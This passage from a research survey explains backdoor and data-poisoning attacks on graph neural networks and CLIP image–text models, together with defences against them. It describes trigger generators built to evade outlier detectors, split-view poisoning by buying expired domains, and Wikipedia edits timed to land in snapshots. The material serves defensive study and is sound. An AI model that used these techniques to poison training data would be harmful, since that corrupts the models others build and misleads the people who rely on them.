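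Their own attack, Ba-Logic, makes two changes. It poisons nodes of the target class that a clean model finds hard to classify, since their neighbours explain the label less well. It also trains the generator to make the trigger matter more than the neighbours. The importance $S(u)$ of a node is the size of the gradient of the target-class score with respect to that node's features, that is, how strongly a small change to them would move the score. The generator pays a penalty unless the trigger's total importance exceeds that of the clean nodes by a margin $M$:

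$$\max\Big(0,\;M-\Big(\sum_{u\in\text{trigger}}S(u)-\sum_{u\in\text{clean}}S(u)\Big)\Big)$$

The margin also keeps training stable, because simply maximising the trigger's importance would let the gradients grow without limit.

Ba-Logic's attack success rate on OGB-arxiv was 98.0%, and the backdoored model's accuracy on clean data was within a percentage point of a clean model's. The success rate was 96.8% after pruning and 93.2% against a defence that drops edges at random. Zhang, Ma and Dai also designed four defences against their own attack, and the best lowered the success rate only to 80.1%. A test by an independent defender would be stronger evidence.

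In clean-label attacks on images, Turner and colleagues made the poisoned images harder to recognise by changing their pixels, but *Boosting Clean Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* reports that such changes fail on whole graphs because message passing amplifies them. The paper proposes placing the trigger nodes far apart, so that their signal reaches more of the graph. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy yet Effective*, instead train clean-label triggers to resemble ordinary parts of the data.

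### Triggers made only of features

An attacker can also leave the links alone and change only the features of existing nodes. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, combine this with correct labels. Their attack, CGBA, works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate GCN and pick nodes of the target class with low confidence and few links. The score is minus the confidence minus a multiple of the number of links, and the attack takes the highest scores. This formula has the minus signs that UGBA's seems to need.
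2. Use a tool for explaining GNNs to find the features that matter most on these nodes.
3. Find one fixed set of values for those features that makes the surrogate most confident in the target class. Penalties keep each node similar to its neighbours and to its former self.

On Pubmed, CGBA had an attack success rate of 96.9% at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. If that poisoning rate is a share of the training nodes, which made up 70% of the graph, it is about 69 nodes. To use the backdoor, the attacker writes the same values into the target node. A spammer could do this alone if the model relies on the profile text, but not if it relies on something like the account's age.

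Similar attacks exist for whole graphs. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes triggers that change only node features for some kinds of data, and uses cosine similarity to compare each graph before and after the change. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses nodes that occur naturally in the training set as the trigger, and leaves the labels and graph structure unchanged.

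### How much access a real attacker would have

These attacks ask for different kinds of access, and some of it would be hard to get.

| Attack | Before or during training | When using the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | Change links and labels in some training graphs | Rewire existing nodes |
| GTA | Supply the pre-trained GNN; for nodes, also have the victim's graph and classifier | Replace part of the graph, including features |
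| UGBA | Have the training graph, add nodes, assign false labels | Attach new nodes to the target |
| Ba-Logic | Add nodes to labelled members of the target class | Attach new nodes to the target |
| CGBA | Have the training data, change features of some labelled nodes | Change the target's own features |

Rewiring is the least plausible step on a social network. On Twitter, an attacker would have to decide who follows whom among 13 accounts around a user, some of which belong to strangers. Adding fake accounts is easier, which Dai and colleagues give as a reason for attaching new nodes. But the users UGBA poisons are also strangers, and where both sides must agree to a friendship, each user would have to accept the link.

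The false labels an attacker needs can be hard to get even where labels come from user reports. Reports mark accounts as malicious, which helps someone who wants honest users blocked, but a spammer who wants to pass as normal needs false "normal" labels. UGBA also needs the features of the whole training graph for its clustering, and an outsider would usually see only the public part of a social network. Its generator can give new nodes almost any features, while a real account acquires some of its features only through months of activity.

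None of the four datasets in the UGBA paper consists of user accounts. Three are citation networks, and the fourth, Flickr, links images that share properties. In a citation network, the counterpart of a fake account is a fake paper. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that if someone using their own attack controls only a few accounts on a network like Facebook, the network's normal growth may soon cancel out the links they added.

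The most realistic test in this literature involves malware. Xi and colleagues attacked a GNN that classifies Android apps by their call graphs, and limited their changes to ones that a working app could contain, such as added calls that do nothing. With changes to both links and features, the ASR was 96.2%, compared with 100% when they could edit the graph freely. They confirmed that the altered apps still worked on a phone. The attack still required the victim to build on the attacker's GNN. Xi and colleagues also concede that someone who decompiled an app might find and remove the useless calls.

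## Detecting graph backdoors by removing edges at random

Deleting the links between dissimilar nodes stopped GTA but not UGBA, which makes its trigger nodes resemble the nodes they attack. However, UGBA controls only the cosine similarity, which depends on the directions of two feature vectors but not their lengths. A node with features (1, 2) and a trigger node with features (10, 20) have a similarity of 1, although the trigger's values are ten times as large. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* reports that UGBA's triggers have unusually large features, which makes them easy to find by other means.

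### Rebuilding nodes with an autoencoder

A graph autoencoder compresses each node's features and links into a short list of numbers, then tries to rebuild the originals. Nearly all the nodes it trains on are genuine, so it rebuilds ordinary nodes well and unusual ones badly. In *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, the defender trains an existing detector of this kind, DOMINANT, on the poisoned graph. The defender then deletes the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors, trains the classifier on the rest, and later applies the same error threshold to new nodes.

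On Pubmed, with 40 poisoned nodes, this lowered the attack success rate from 86.6% to zero for GTA and from 92.3% to zero for UGBA. The detector also removed genuine nodes, since the deleted 3% comes to about 480 nodes and the triggers contained only 120, but clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. Random triggers with features modelled on real nodes passed the detector but succeeded only about 30% of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing among three classes.

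### Triggers that look like ordinary nodes

The same paper presents an attack that gets past this detector, DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack). The attacker trains the trigger generator $g$ together with a detector $f_d$ of their own, which estimates the probability that a node is genuine:

$$\min_{g}\ \max_{f_d}\ \sum_{v}\log f_d(v)+\sum_{u}\log\big(1-f_d(u)\big)$$

Here $v$ runs over genuine nodes and $u$ over trigger nodes. Training the detector raises this sum and training the generator lowers it, until the trigger nodes are hard to tell from genuine ones. The attacker uses only typical nodes as the genuine examples. Real datasets contain some outliers, and if the detector learned to accept these as genuine, the generator could produce similar nodes, which the defender's outlier filter would remove.

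A model learns ordinary-looking triggers less easily than odd ones, so DPGBA also trains its triggers to move the poisoned nodes close together in the surrogate's feature space, near genuine nodes of the target class. It gives more weight to nodes on which the attack still fails. A node that the surrogate assigns to the target class with probability $p$ has weight $e^{-p}$, which is 0.90 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.41 at $p = 0.9$.

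With the outlier filter in place, DPGBA's ASR was above 90% on all four datasets, and clean accuracy was within half a percentage point of a clean model's. When the researchers trained the generator without the detector, the filter removed almost all the generated triggers.

### RIGBD step by step

If a defense recognizes triggers by their appearance, an attacker can change how they look. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the trigger's effect on the model. The team includes all four researchers who developed DPGBA. A backdoored model puts a poisoned node in the target class because of the trigger, so removing the link to the trigger should sharply change the model's prediction for that node. Removing one link from an ordinary node usually changes the prediction little.

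The obvious test is to remove each link in turn. This fails if two links join the trigger to the node, because removing one leaves the other. It is also slow. On OGB-arxiv it took 42.56 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds for ten rounds of random removal. The defence, called RIGBD, therefore removes many links at once:

1. Train a GNN on the poisoned graph, so that it learns the backdoor.
2. Record its predicted probabilities $p_i$ for each labelled node $i$.
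3. Delete each link (edge) in the graph with probability $\beta$ and record the new probabilities $p_i^k$. Do this $K$ times, starting from the full graph each time. The main experiments use $\beta=0.5$ and $K=20$.
4. Give each node the score $s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(p_i,\,p_i^k)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ.
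5. Sort the nodes by score and take the label of the highest one as the target class. Go down the list until two nodes in a row have other labels, and treat the nodes above them as suspects.
6. Train a new GNN that gives the suspects a low probability of belonging to the target class.

Suppose the model adds up a score from each neighbour and chooses the target class if the total is positive. A poisoned node has ten genuine neighbours that score −1 each and one trigger node that scores 20. The total is at least 10 whenever the link to the trigger survives. Removing that link leaves no positive score, so the prediction flips. With $\beta=0.5$, the link is removed in about 10 of 20 trials, and the chance that it survives all 20 is about one in a million. If two links joined the trigger to the node, both would be removed in about 5 of the 20 trials.

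A clean node with ten neighbours that all score −1 keeps a negative total whichever links remain, so its prediction never flips. Even if three of the ten scored +1, the prediction would flip in only about 5% of trials. When a trial removes all of a node's links, RIGBD restores them, so a poisoned node with no genuine neighbours would always keep its trigger, and this test would probably miss it.

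In the first four steps, the GNN uses only the features of a node's neighbours, not the node's own. Otherwise, removing links would give the node's own features more weight, which could shift the predictions for clean nodes too. In a simple average, for example, the node's share would rise from 1/11 with ten neighbours to 1/6 with five. The GNN trained in the last step can use the node's own features as well.

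### What the theory guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove that clean nodes stay stable under several conditions. Each node's features must come from a distribution that depends only on its class. The features must be independent of one another, with no value larger than $B$ in size, and the proof also assumes that every node has the same number of links. For one layer of the network, the expected representation of a clean node is then the same before and after the removal. If $d$ neighbours remain, the chance that the representation $h$ is at least $t$ away from this expected value is limited by

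$$P\big(\|h-\mathbb{E}[h]\|\ge t\big)\le 2M\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\Big)$$

where $M$ is the number of features and $\rho$ is the most that the layer's weights can stretch a vector.

The limit shrinks as $d$ grows, but it is very loose for graphs like those tested. No representation can be longer than $\rho B\sqrt{M}$, and setting $t$ to this length makes the right-hand side $2Me^{-d/2}$. With the 128 features of OGB-arxiv, this is below 1 only when at least 12 neighbours remain. An average paper in that network has about 14 links and keeps about 7, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for such a paper.

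For poisoned nodes, the paper proves only that the link to the trigger disappears $K\beta$ times on average. It assumes that the prediction then changes, and the experiments support this assumption. With ten rounds of removal on OGB-arxiv under the UGBA attack, poisoned nodes had an average score of 10.67, while clean nodes with one to three links averaged between 0.57 and 0.79. The gap was smaller on Texas, a graph in which linked nodes tend to differ. There, poisoned nodes averaged 4.10 and clean nodes averaged up to 1.48.

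### Why deleting the suspects is not enough

DPGBA's triggers resemble the usual neighbours of the target class, so they can mislead even a model trained on clean data. On Cora, their ASR against such a model was 34.7%, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. The detector also misses some poisoned nodes, which would leave part of the backdoor in the training data.

RIGBD therefore keeps the suspects and their triggers in the graph and trains the new model to minimise

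$$\sum_{i\in\text{suspects}}\log f(v_i)_{\text{target}}+\sum_{j\notin\text{suspects}}\ell\big(f(v_j),y_j\big)$$

Minimizing the first sum trains the model to give the suspects a lower probability of belonging to the target class, and so not to follow the trigger. This can work even when the detector finds only a few of the poisoned nodes. In a deliberately weak setting, with $K=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, a given link has a 19% chance of being removed at least once, and the detector found 17.4% of the poisoned nodes. Training against these few still lowered the ASR to 1.86%, while deleting them and training normally left it at around 80%.

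On OGB-arxiv, with 565 poisoned nodes, the full method gave these results:

| Attack | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR, pruning (%) | ASR, outlier filter (%) | ASR, RIGBD (%) | Clean accuracy, RIGBD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 75.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 66.5 |
| UGBA | 98.8 | 93.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 65.2 |
| DPGBA | 95.6 | 90.5 | 93.3 | 0.00 | 65.2 |

Across six datasets, the highest ASR against RIGBD was 0.34%. A majority vote over copies of the graph with links removed at random did much worse on OGB-arxiv. DPGBA still had an ASR of 41.2%, and clean accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 65.8% for a model trained on the clean graph. Accuracy fell because the model has to classify every node with many of its links missing. RIGBD removes links only to find suspicious nodes, and running it on an unpoisoned graph lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

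These three attacks are older than RIGBD, and none was designed to survive the removal of links. An attacker who knows the method could join each trigger to its node with more than the two links that Zhang and colleagues tried. With five links, only one trial in 32 would remove them all.

### Conflicting results for RIGBD

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, tested RIGBD again to compare it with a defence of their own. They tuned the attacks to be strong before applying any defence. Over four attacks and four datasets, the average ASR under RIGBD was 55.4%. The results for DPGBA differ sharply from the original ones:

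| Dataset | Poisoned nodes, original test | ASR, original test (%) | Poisoned nodes, new test | ASR, new test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 40 | 0.01 | 10 | 75.5 |
| Pubmed | 160 | 0.03 | 40 | 95.9 |
| Flickr | 160 | 0.00 | 160 | 85.7 |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 0.00 | 565 | 61.5 |

Fewer poisoned nodes might explain the difference on Cora and Pubmed. RIGBD infers the target class from the single node with the highest score, so if that node is clean, the defence may train against the wrong class. But both tests used the same number of poisoned nodes on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, so the cause there must be something else, such as how each team tuned the attack or the defence. Pan and colleagues (2026), who also propose a competing method, found in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* that RIGBD kept the success rate of attacks with attached triggers below 15%. That is much closer to the original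 result, but RIGBD's near-zero figures are hard to rely on until someone explains the gap.

### Experts that rely on different neighbours

*Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) uses a mixture of experts, a model that contains several networks and a router that picks a few of them for each input. Feng, Ma and Dai trained an ordinary mixture of 48 GNNs on OGB-arxiv and attacked it with UGBA. About 20% of the experts had an ASR below 20%, apparently because they relied on neighbours other than the trigger. But the router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to these experts.

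The RGMoE defence tries to create more robust experts and to use them more often. For each expert, it estimates how much each neighbour contributes to that expert's representation of a node, and training penalises pairs of experts whose estimates are too similar. A trigger node that strongly influences one expert should then have less influence on another. RIGBD gets a similar variety from a single network by removing different links from its input.

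To train the router, Feng and colleagues find nodes where the experts disagree, since a trigger is likely to fool only some of them. On these nodes, they train the router to rely less on experts whose predictions agree and more on those that differ. This makes sense while most experts are vulnerable to the trigger. If the diversity penalty made most experts robust, the ones that differ would be those the trigger had fooled.

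The method is also meant to defend against attacks that rewire existing links or inject nodes without planting a backdoor, and Feng and colleagues report that it is more robust than earlier methods against all three kinds of attack. An attacker who knows the design would look for a trigger that causes the same error in every expert, because the router could not then use disagreement among the experts to flag the node.

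### PRAETORIAN: inside and outside the trigger

Yang and colleagues propose PRAETORIAN, a defence based on the fact that any attached trigger must outweigh a node's genuine neighbours to change its predicted class. The attacker can do this with many trigger nodes that each have a little influence, or with a few that each have a lot. PRAETORIAN gives every node a score for each possibility.

The internal-correlation score comes from an autoencoder that hides a node's features and rebuilds them from the node's surroundings. Nodes with a low reconstruction error get a high score, since the nodes of a trigger form a repeated pattern that the autoencoder can memorise. The outlier filter that DPGBA evades instead removes nodes with a high error. For the external-influence score, PRAETORIAN hides a node's features from an ordinary classifier and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours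 change.

PRAETORIAN combines the two scores, passes high scores on to the nodes that the triggers are attached to, and sorts the results. It cuts the list at the largest gap between successive scores, but only if the scores form two clear groups. It then trains a new model on the remaining nodes and, like RIGBD, trains it not to give the suspect nodes the target label.

The defence needs both scores. On OGB-arxiv, GTA still had an ASR of 96.0% when the defence used only internal correlation, and DPGBA had 92.7% when it used only external influence. With both scores, neither attack succeeded. The average ASR fell from 85.0% to 0.55% across GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and random triggers on Cora, Pubmed, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Clean accuracy averaged 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to older defences, because Yang and colleagues used pruning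 and the outlier filter only during training, although both can also screen new nodes.

They also tested five adaptive attacks:

| Adaptive attack | Result against PRAETORIAN |
|---|---|
| One trigger node, attached only to nodes already in the target class | ASR of at most 18.1% |
| Random noise in the trigger features, with many poisoned nodes or large triggers | ASR above 80% possible, but clean accuracy falls by more than 10 points |
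| Triggers optimised with knowledge of the defence | ASR close to 0% |
| Weak triggers in training, strong ones in use | ASR of 0% |
| Several target classes at once | ASR of 0% for DPGBA and 2.2% for UGBA |

The single-node attack did best with ten poisoned nodes, of which the detector found 28%. Poisoning more nodes made the attack weaker because the pattern became easier to detect. The noisy triggers show that a determined attacker can defeat the defence, but doing so lowers the model's accuracy. That drop matters only if the victim notices it, and someone who has never trained on a clean version of the graph may not know what accuracy to expect. The people who built the defence also designed all five attacks, so an outside team might find a stronger attack.

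### Triggers that leave the links alone

RIGBD assumes that a link carries the trigger. SPEAR, a recent attack, violates this assumption because it changes only the features of existing nodes. When Pan and colleagues removed links around nodes poisoned by SPEAR, the predictions changed no more than they did for clean nodes. Against RIGBD, SPEAR's attack success rate was above 60% on every dataset they tested and above 89% on most.

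They therefore looked for something that both kinds of attack disturb, and chose what they call feature-based homophily. It compares a node's features $x_v$ with the combined features of its neighbours $N(v)$:

$$H(v)=\text{sim}\big(x_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{x_u: u\in N(v)\}\big)$$

AGGR can be an average, and sim is cosine similarity in their measurements. Pruning checks one link at a time, while this checks whether a node fits its surroundings as a whole. A new trigger node changes the surroundings of the node it joins, and a feature trigger changes the node itself. Pan and colleagues present a proof that any effective backdoor attack makes the average of $H$ lower for poisoned nodes than for clean ones, and they measured it for four attacks:

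| Average $H$ | OGB-arxiv, clean | OGB-arxiv, poisoned | OGB-arxiv, trigger nodes | Flickr, clean | Flickr, poisoned | Flickr, trigger nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.83 | 0.58 | −0.10 | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| UGBA | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| DPGBA | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.27 | −0.10 |
| SPEAR | 0.81 | 0.09 | none | 0.32 | 0.31 | none |

DPGBA's trigger nodes look normal compared with the graph as a whole but not compared with their own neighbours. Pruning links between dissimilar nodes should therefore weaken the attack, but it had little effect in the RIGBD tests. The two teams may have run DPGBA with different settings.

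A lower average does not always let a defender pick out individual nodes. SPEAR's poisoned nodes stand out clearly on OGB-arxiv, but on Flickr the difference is only 0.01. Pan and colleagues' defence, CoGBD, therefore trains a network to reconstruct how nodes and their neighbourhoods fit together, rather than applying a simple cut-off to $H$. It treats nodes with large reconstruction errors as suspects. As in RIGBD, a new model then learns to be less confident about the suspects' labels. CoGBD weights each suspect to limit the damage from false alarms. Pan and colleagues report that this greatly reduces the ASR of both kinds of attack and keeps clean accuracy competitive.

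An adaptive attacker would try to keep each poisoned node similar to its neighbours. UGBA already does this for its trigger nodes, whose similarity scores on OGB-arxiv are almost as high as those of clean nodes. CGBA, which alters only node features and uses correct labels, penalises changes that make a node unlike its neighbours, so it should be a harder test for this defence than SPEAR.

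## Poisoning image–text models through web data

OpenAI's CLIP learns from pictures and their captions on the web. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes a training set of 400 million such pairs. Nobody can check that many captions by hand, so an attacker can use plainly false ones, which would be risky in a labelled dataset that people review. The attacker still has to get the false pairs into the training set.

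### Contrastive training with three pairs

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which map pictures and captions into the same feature space. Training pulls each picture towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the same batch. Let $s_{jk}$ be the cosine similarity between picture $j$ and caption $k$. For a batch of $N$ pairs, the contrastive loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right)$$

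The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right caption for picture $j$, and the second is the probability it gives to the right picture for caption $j$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity affect these probabilities.

Take a batch of three pairs with these similarities and $\tau=0.2$:

| | "a dog in a park" | "a boat at sea" | "a basketball game" |
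|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Boat photo | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Basketball photo | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

For the dog photo, the right caption gets a probability of $e^3/(e^3+e^1+e^0)=0.84$, which contributes $-\ln 0.84=0.17$ to the loss. Averaged over all six choices (three captions and three pictures), the loss is 0.14.

Suppose an attacker replaces the basketball photo with a photo of their own dog and keeps the basketball caption. The model encodes the photo as a dog, so the similarities in the last row are 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The basketball caption gets a probability of only 0.04, and the loss rises to 0.93. Training can bring the loss back to 0.14 by moving this photo in feature space until its similarities are 0, 0 and 0.6 again, so that the model treats this particular dog as a basketball game.

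A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the description that best matches the picture. Users can also train a small classifier on the image encoder's outputs.

### Three poisoned pairs in three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP-style models on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. For targeted poisoning, they picked one image and an unrelated label, then added the image to the training set several times, each time with a different caption containing that label. They took the captions from the training set or made them from the 80 templates that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification.

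The captions have to vary because the model can fit a false pair in two ways. It can move the picture towards the caption, as the attacker wants, or move the caption towards the picture, which leaves the picture's classification unchanged. When many different captions are paired with the same picture, moving the picture is easier than moving all the captions.

With three poisoned pairs (0.0001% of the data), the model gave the target image the attacker's label, out of 1,000 possible classes, 40% of the time. On a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Each success rate comes from 32 trained models. Carlini and Terzis describe the larger dataset as not much harder to poison, but the attack there used five times as many poisoned pairs and succeeded half as often, though 15 pairs is still very few.

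The backdoor attack used many different images, each with a 16 × 16 pixel checkerboard patch and a caption for the target label. The patch covers about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image. With 300 poisoned pairs (0.01%), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time in zero-shot classification. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy on clean images.

Training 32 models for every setting is expensive, so for further tests Carlini and Terzis measured how alike the model finds two unrelated images once both carry the patch. Ordinary pairs of images had an average similarity of about 0.1. With the patch it was 0.78, five standard deviations higher. They call this distance the backdoor z-score. (Their printed formula divides by the variance, but the reported values fit the standard deviation.)

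The tests gave several results:

- With 300 poisoned images, the z-score stayed about the same whether the training set had 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it fell once the set had more than a million.
- A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did.
- A 2 × 2 patch failed and a 4 × 4 patch worked. Patches larger than 16 × 16 brought no clear improvement.
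- With few poisoned images, the patch had to be in the same corner every time. Above about 300, random positions worked much better.

The first of these resembles a later finding for language models, in which about 250 documents were enough at every model size tested.

The attack on CLIP needs to poison only about 0.01% of the training pairs. Carlini and Terzis contrast this with earlier attacks on supervised classifiers, which needed about 1% of the training data, equivalent to 4 million pairs for CLIP. Much of the difference comes from the false captions, which an attacker can use because nobody reviews them. The earlier attacks were clean-label, whereas Chen and colleagues' face-recognition backdoor, which also used false labels, needed only about 0.008%. Carlini and Terzis also note that the gap between how well a model fits its training data and how well it fits new data is larger for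 contrastive models than for supervised classifiers. This makes it easier for a few false pairs to affect the model.

### Buying the website behind a picture

Carlini and Terzis added their poisoned pairs directly to the data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an outsider could do this. Many large image–text datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and leave out the images themselves because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Everyone who uses one of these datasets has to download the images, which may have changed since the list was made.

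Website owners rent their domain names and sometimes let them expire. Anyone can then buy the name and return any picture they like to people who download the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. They counted the images on expired domains in 2022 and worked out how many an attacker could control for $1,000:

| Dataset | Published | Images on expired domains (%) | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 (%) |
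|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (faces) | 2010 | 6.48 | at least 0.32 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 1.04 | at least 0.08 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71 | at least 0.05 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51 | at least 0.10 |

Older datasets generally have more expired domains, but new ones have some too. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out because it had taken nearly a year to collect. An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

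To see whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned only error messages, so they did not poison any data.

Split-view attackers control the images but cannot change the captions, so they have to find captions in the list that already suit their purpose and buy the domains that host the matching images. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on a local copy of LAION-400M, using only captions for images on domains that would cost at most $1,000 in total. Replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) made the model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts and made a safety filter flag a harmless image as sexual content in more than 90%. The researchers trained only one model, so these figures are little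 evidence of how much the result would vary between training runs.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already done this. In Conceptual Captions, one domain had a new owner and served different images, but the owner was a domain reseller showing advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M.

### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

Wikipedia's editors revert most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will rarely end up in training data. But AI developers usually train on Wikipedia's official snapshots, which at the time of the study began on the 1st and 20th of each month. A false edit in a snapshot stays there even after editors correct the live article.

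The attacker has to know when the snapshot will reach a particular article. The software copies articles in a fixed order and at a similar speed each time, so if $t_0$ is the start of the snapshot and $t_i$ the time it reaches article $i$,

$$t_i\approx t_0+(t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

If the last snapshot reached an article 14 hours after it started, the next one will probably reach it after about 14 hours too. The article's edit history shows when the last snapshot copied it, since the snapshot includes edits made before that time and omits later ones. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour on average. About 32% of reversions take longer than an hour.

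They combined these figures into a cautious estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. For other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These are upper limits in one respect, because Wikipedia would block an account that made so many false edits, though an attacker who only wanted to change a few articles would not have that problem. The researchers did not test the attack by editing Wikipedia.

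### Fixes and their costs

A dataset's publisher can prevent split-view poisoning by listing a cryptographic hash of each image, so that users can discard any download whose hash does not match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the publishers, six datasets, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, added hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. Three datasets released after the paper's first version still lacked hashes.

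Checking hashes discards much of the data. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original files. Most of the other 1.8 million had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match it. Neither kind of hash detects an image that was already poisoned when the publisher made the list.

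Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimate would protect 89.5% of them from a malicious edit timed to the snapshot. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes, and the day's delay would raise that to 90%. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the vulnerability. Neither fix helps with general crawls of the web, where no trusted editor checks the pages.

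### Semantic Shield

A defender who cannot verify the source of every pair can try to make training less sensitive to poison. Ishmam and Thomas (2024), in *Semantic Shield*, rely on the fact that a checkerboard patch has nothing to do with what the caption describes. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model lists visual features that fit each caption or class, such as paws and fur for a dog.
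2. During training, the image encoder learns which parts of each picture match these features.
3. A penalty discourages the encoder from paying attention to parts that match none of them.
4. Pairs whose pictures match the features poorly overall get less weight in the contrastive loss.

They tested it on COCO and Flickr30k, two collections of captioned photographs. For images with a trigger, they measured how often a caption for the attacker's target class was among the model's ten closest captions:

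| Target caption in the top ten (%) | COCO, patch | COCO, faint distortion (WaNet) | Flickr30k, patch | Flickr30k, faint distortion (WaNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.4 | 100 | 98.2 | 100 |
| CleanCLIP | 17.9 | 23.7 | 5.1 | 29.2 |
| Semantic Shield | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CleanCLIP, an earlier defence, fine-tunes the two encoders separately on clean data to break the link between the trigger and the target caption. Semantic Shield also reduced the effect of targeted poisoning that paired dogs with boat captions, cutting the top-ten rate on COCO from 82.0% to 2.5%. The defended models still found the right captions for clean pictures about as well as before. In the COCO patch test, for example, the right caption was in the top ten 79.5% of the time, compared with 81.6% without the defence.

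Ishmam and Thomas give a puzzlingly low poisoning rate for the backdoors, 0.01% of the training set, which would be about three of Flickr30k's roughly 30,000 images. Carlini and Terzis never tried a backdoor with fewer than 75 poisoned images, so a success rate near 100% from so few would be surprising. The defence also needs pictures with recognisable parts, and Ishmam and Thomas expect it to do less well on charts or abstract text. The attention penalty would not suppress a trigger that fits the caption, such as a particular kind of collar on a dog, so an attacker could try one.

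### Filtering pairs before training

Newer defences try to remove poisoned pairs before training. The simplest, CLIPScore, uses an existing CLIP model to score how well each caption fits its picture and discards the worst pairs. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared CLIPScore with several other filters, including its own method and VDC, which uses vision-language models to look for contradictions between picture and text.

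TraceGuard compares each pair with similar pairs in the dataset. It finds the ten pictures most like picture $i$ and computes the average similarity between their captions and caption $i$:

$$S(i)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\text{sim}(c_i,c_j)$$

A dog photo with a basketball caption scores low because neighbouring pictures have captions about dogs. TraceGuard also looks for phrases that recur unusually often and checks whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. It ranks all pairs in five ways and looks for groups of pairs near the top of several rankings. It doesn't require an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned.

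| Poisoned pairs removed (%) | CLIPScore | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch backdoor | 97.4 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Targeted poisoning | 100 | 32.0 | 100 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7 | 93.8 | 91.3 |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3 | 89.7 | 100 |
| Text-guided backdoor | 9.1 | 74.7 | 100 |
| Average over 19 attacks | 36.5 | 46.9 | 98.4 |
| Clean pairs removed, average | 4.6 | 23.0 | 5.4 |

Even the simplest filter removed nearly all the poison from the first two attacks, the kinds Carlini and Terzis demonstrated. Anyone who already has a good CLIP model can therefore find false captions easily. Attackers have responded by making the captions appear to match the images.

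When models were trained on data filtered by TraceGuard, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. But *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), which poisons CLIP through its captions, still succeeded 94.0% of the time after TraceGuard removed 91% of the poisoned pairs. In a separate test, removing every poisoned pair lowered its success rate to 1.55%.

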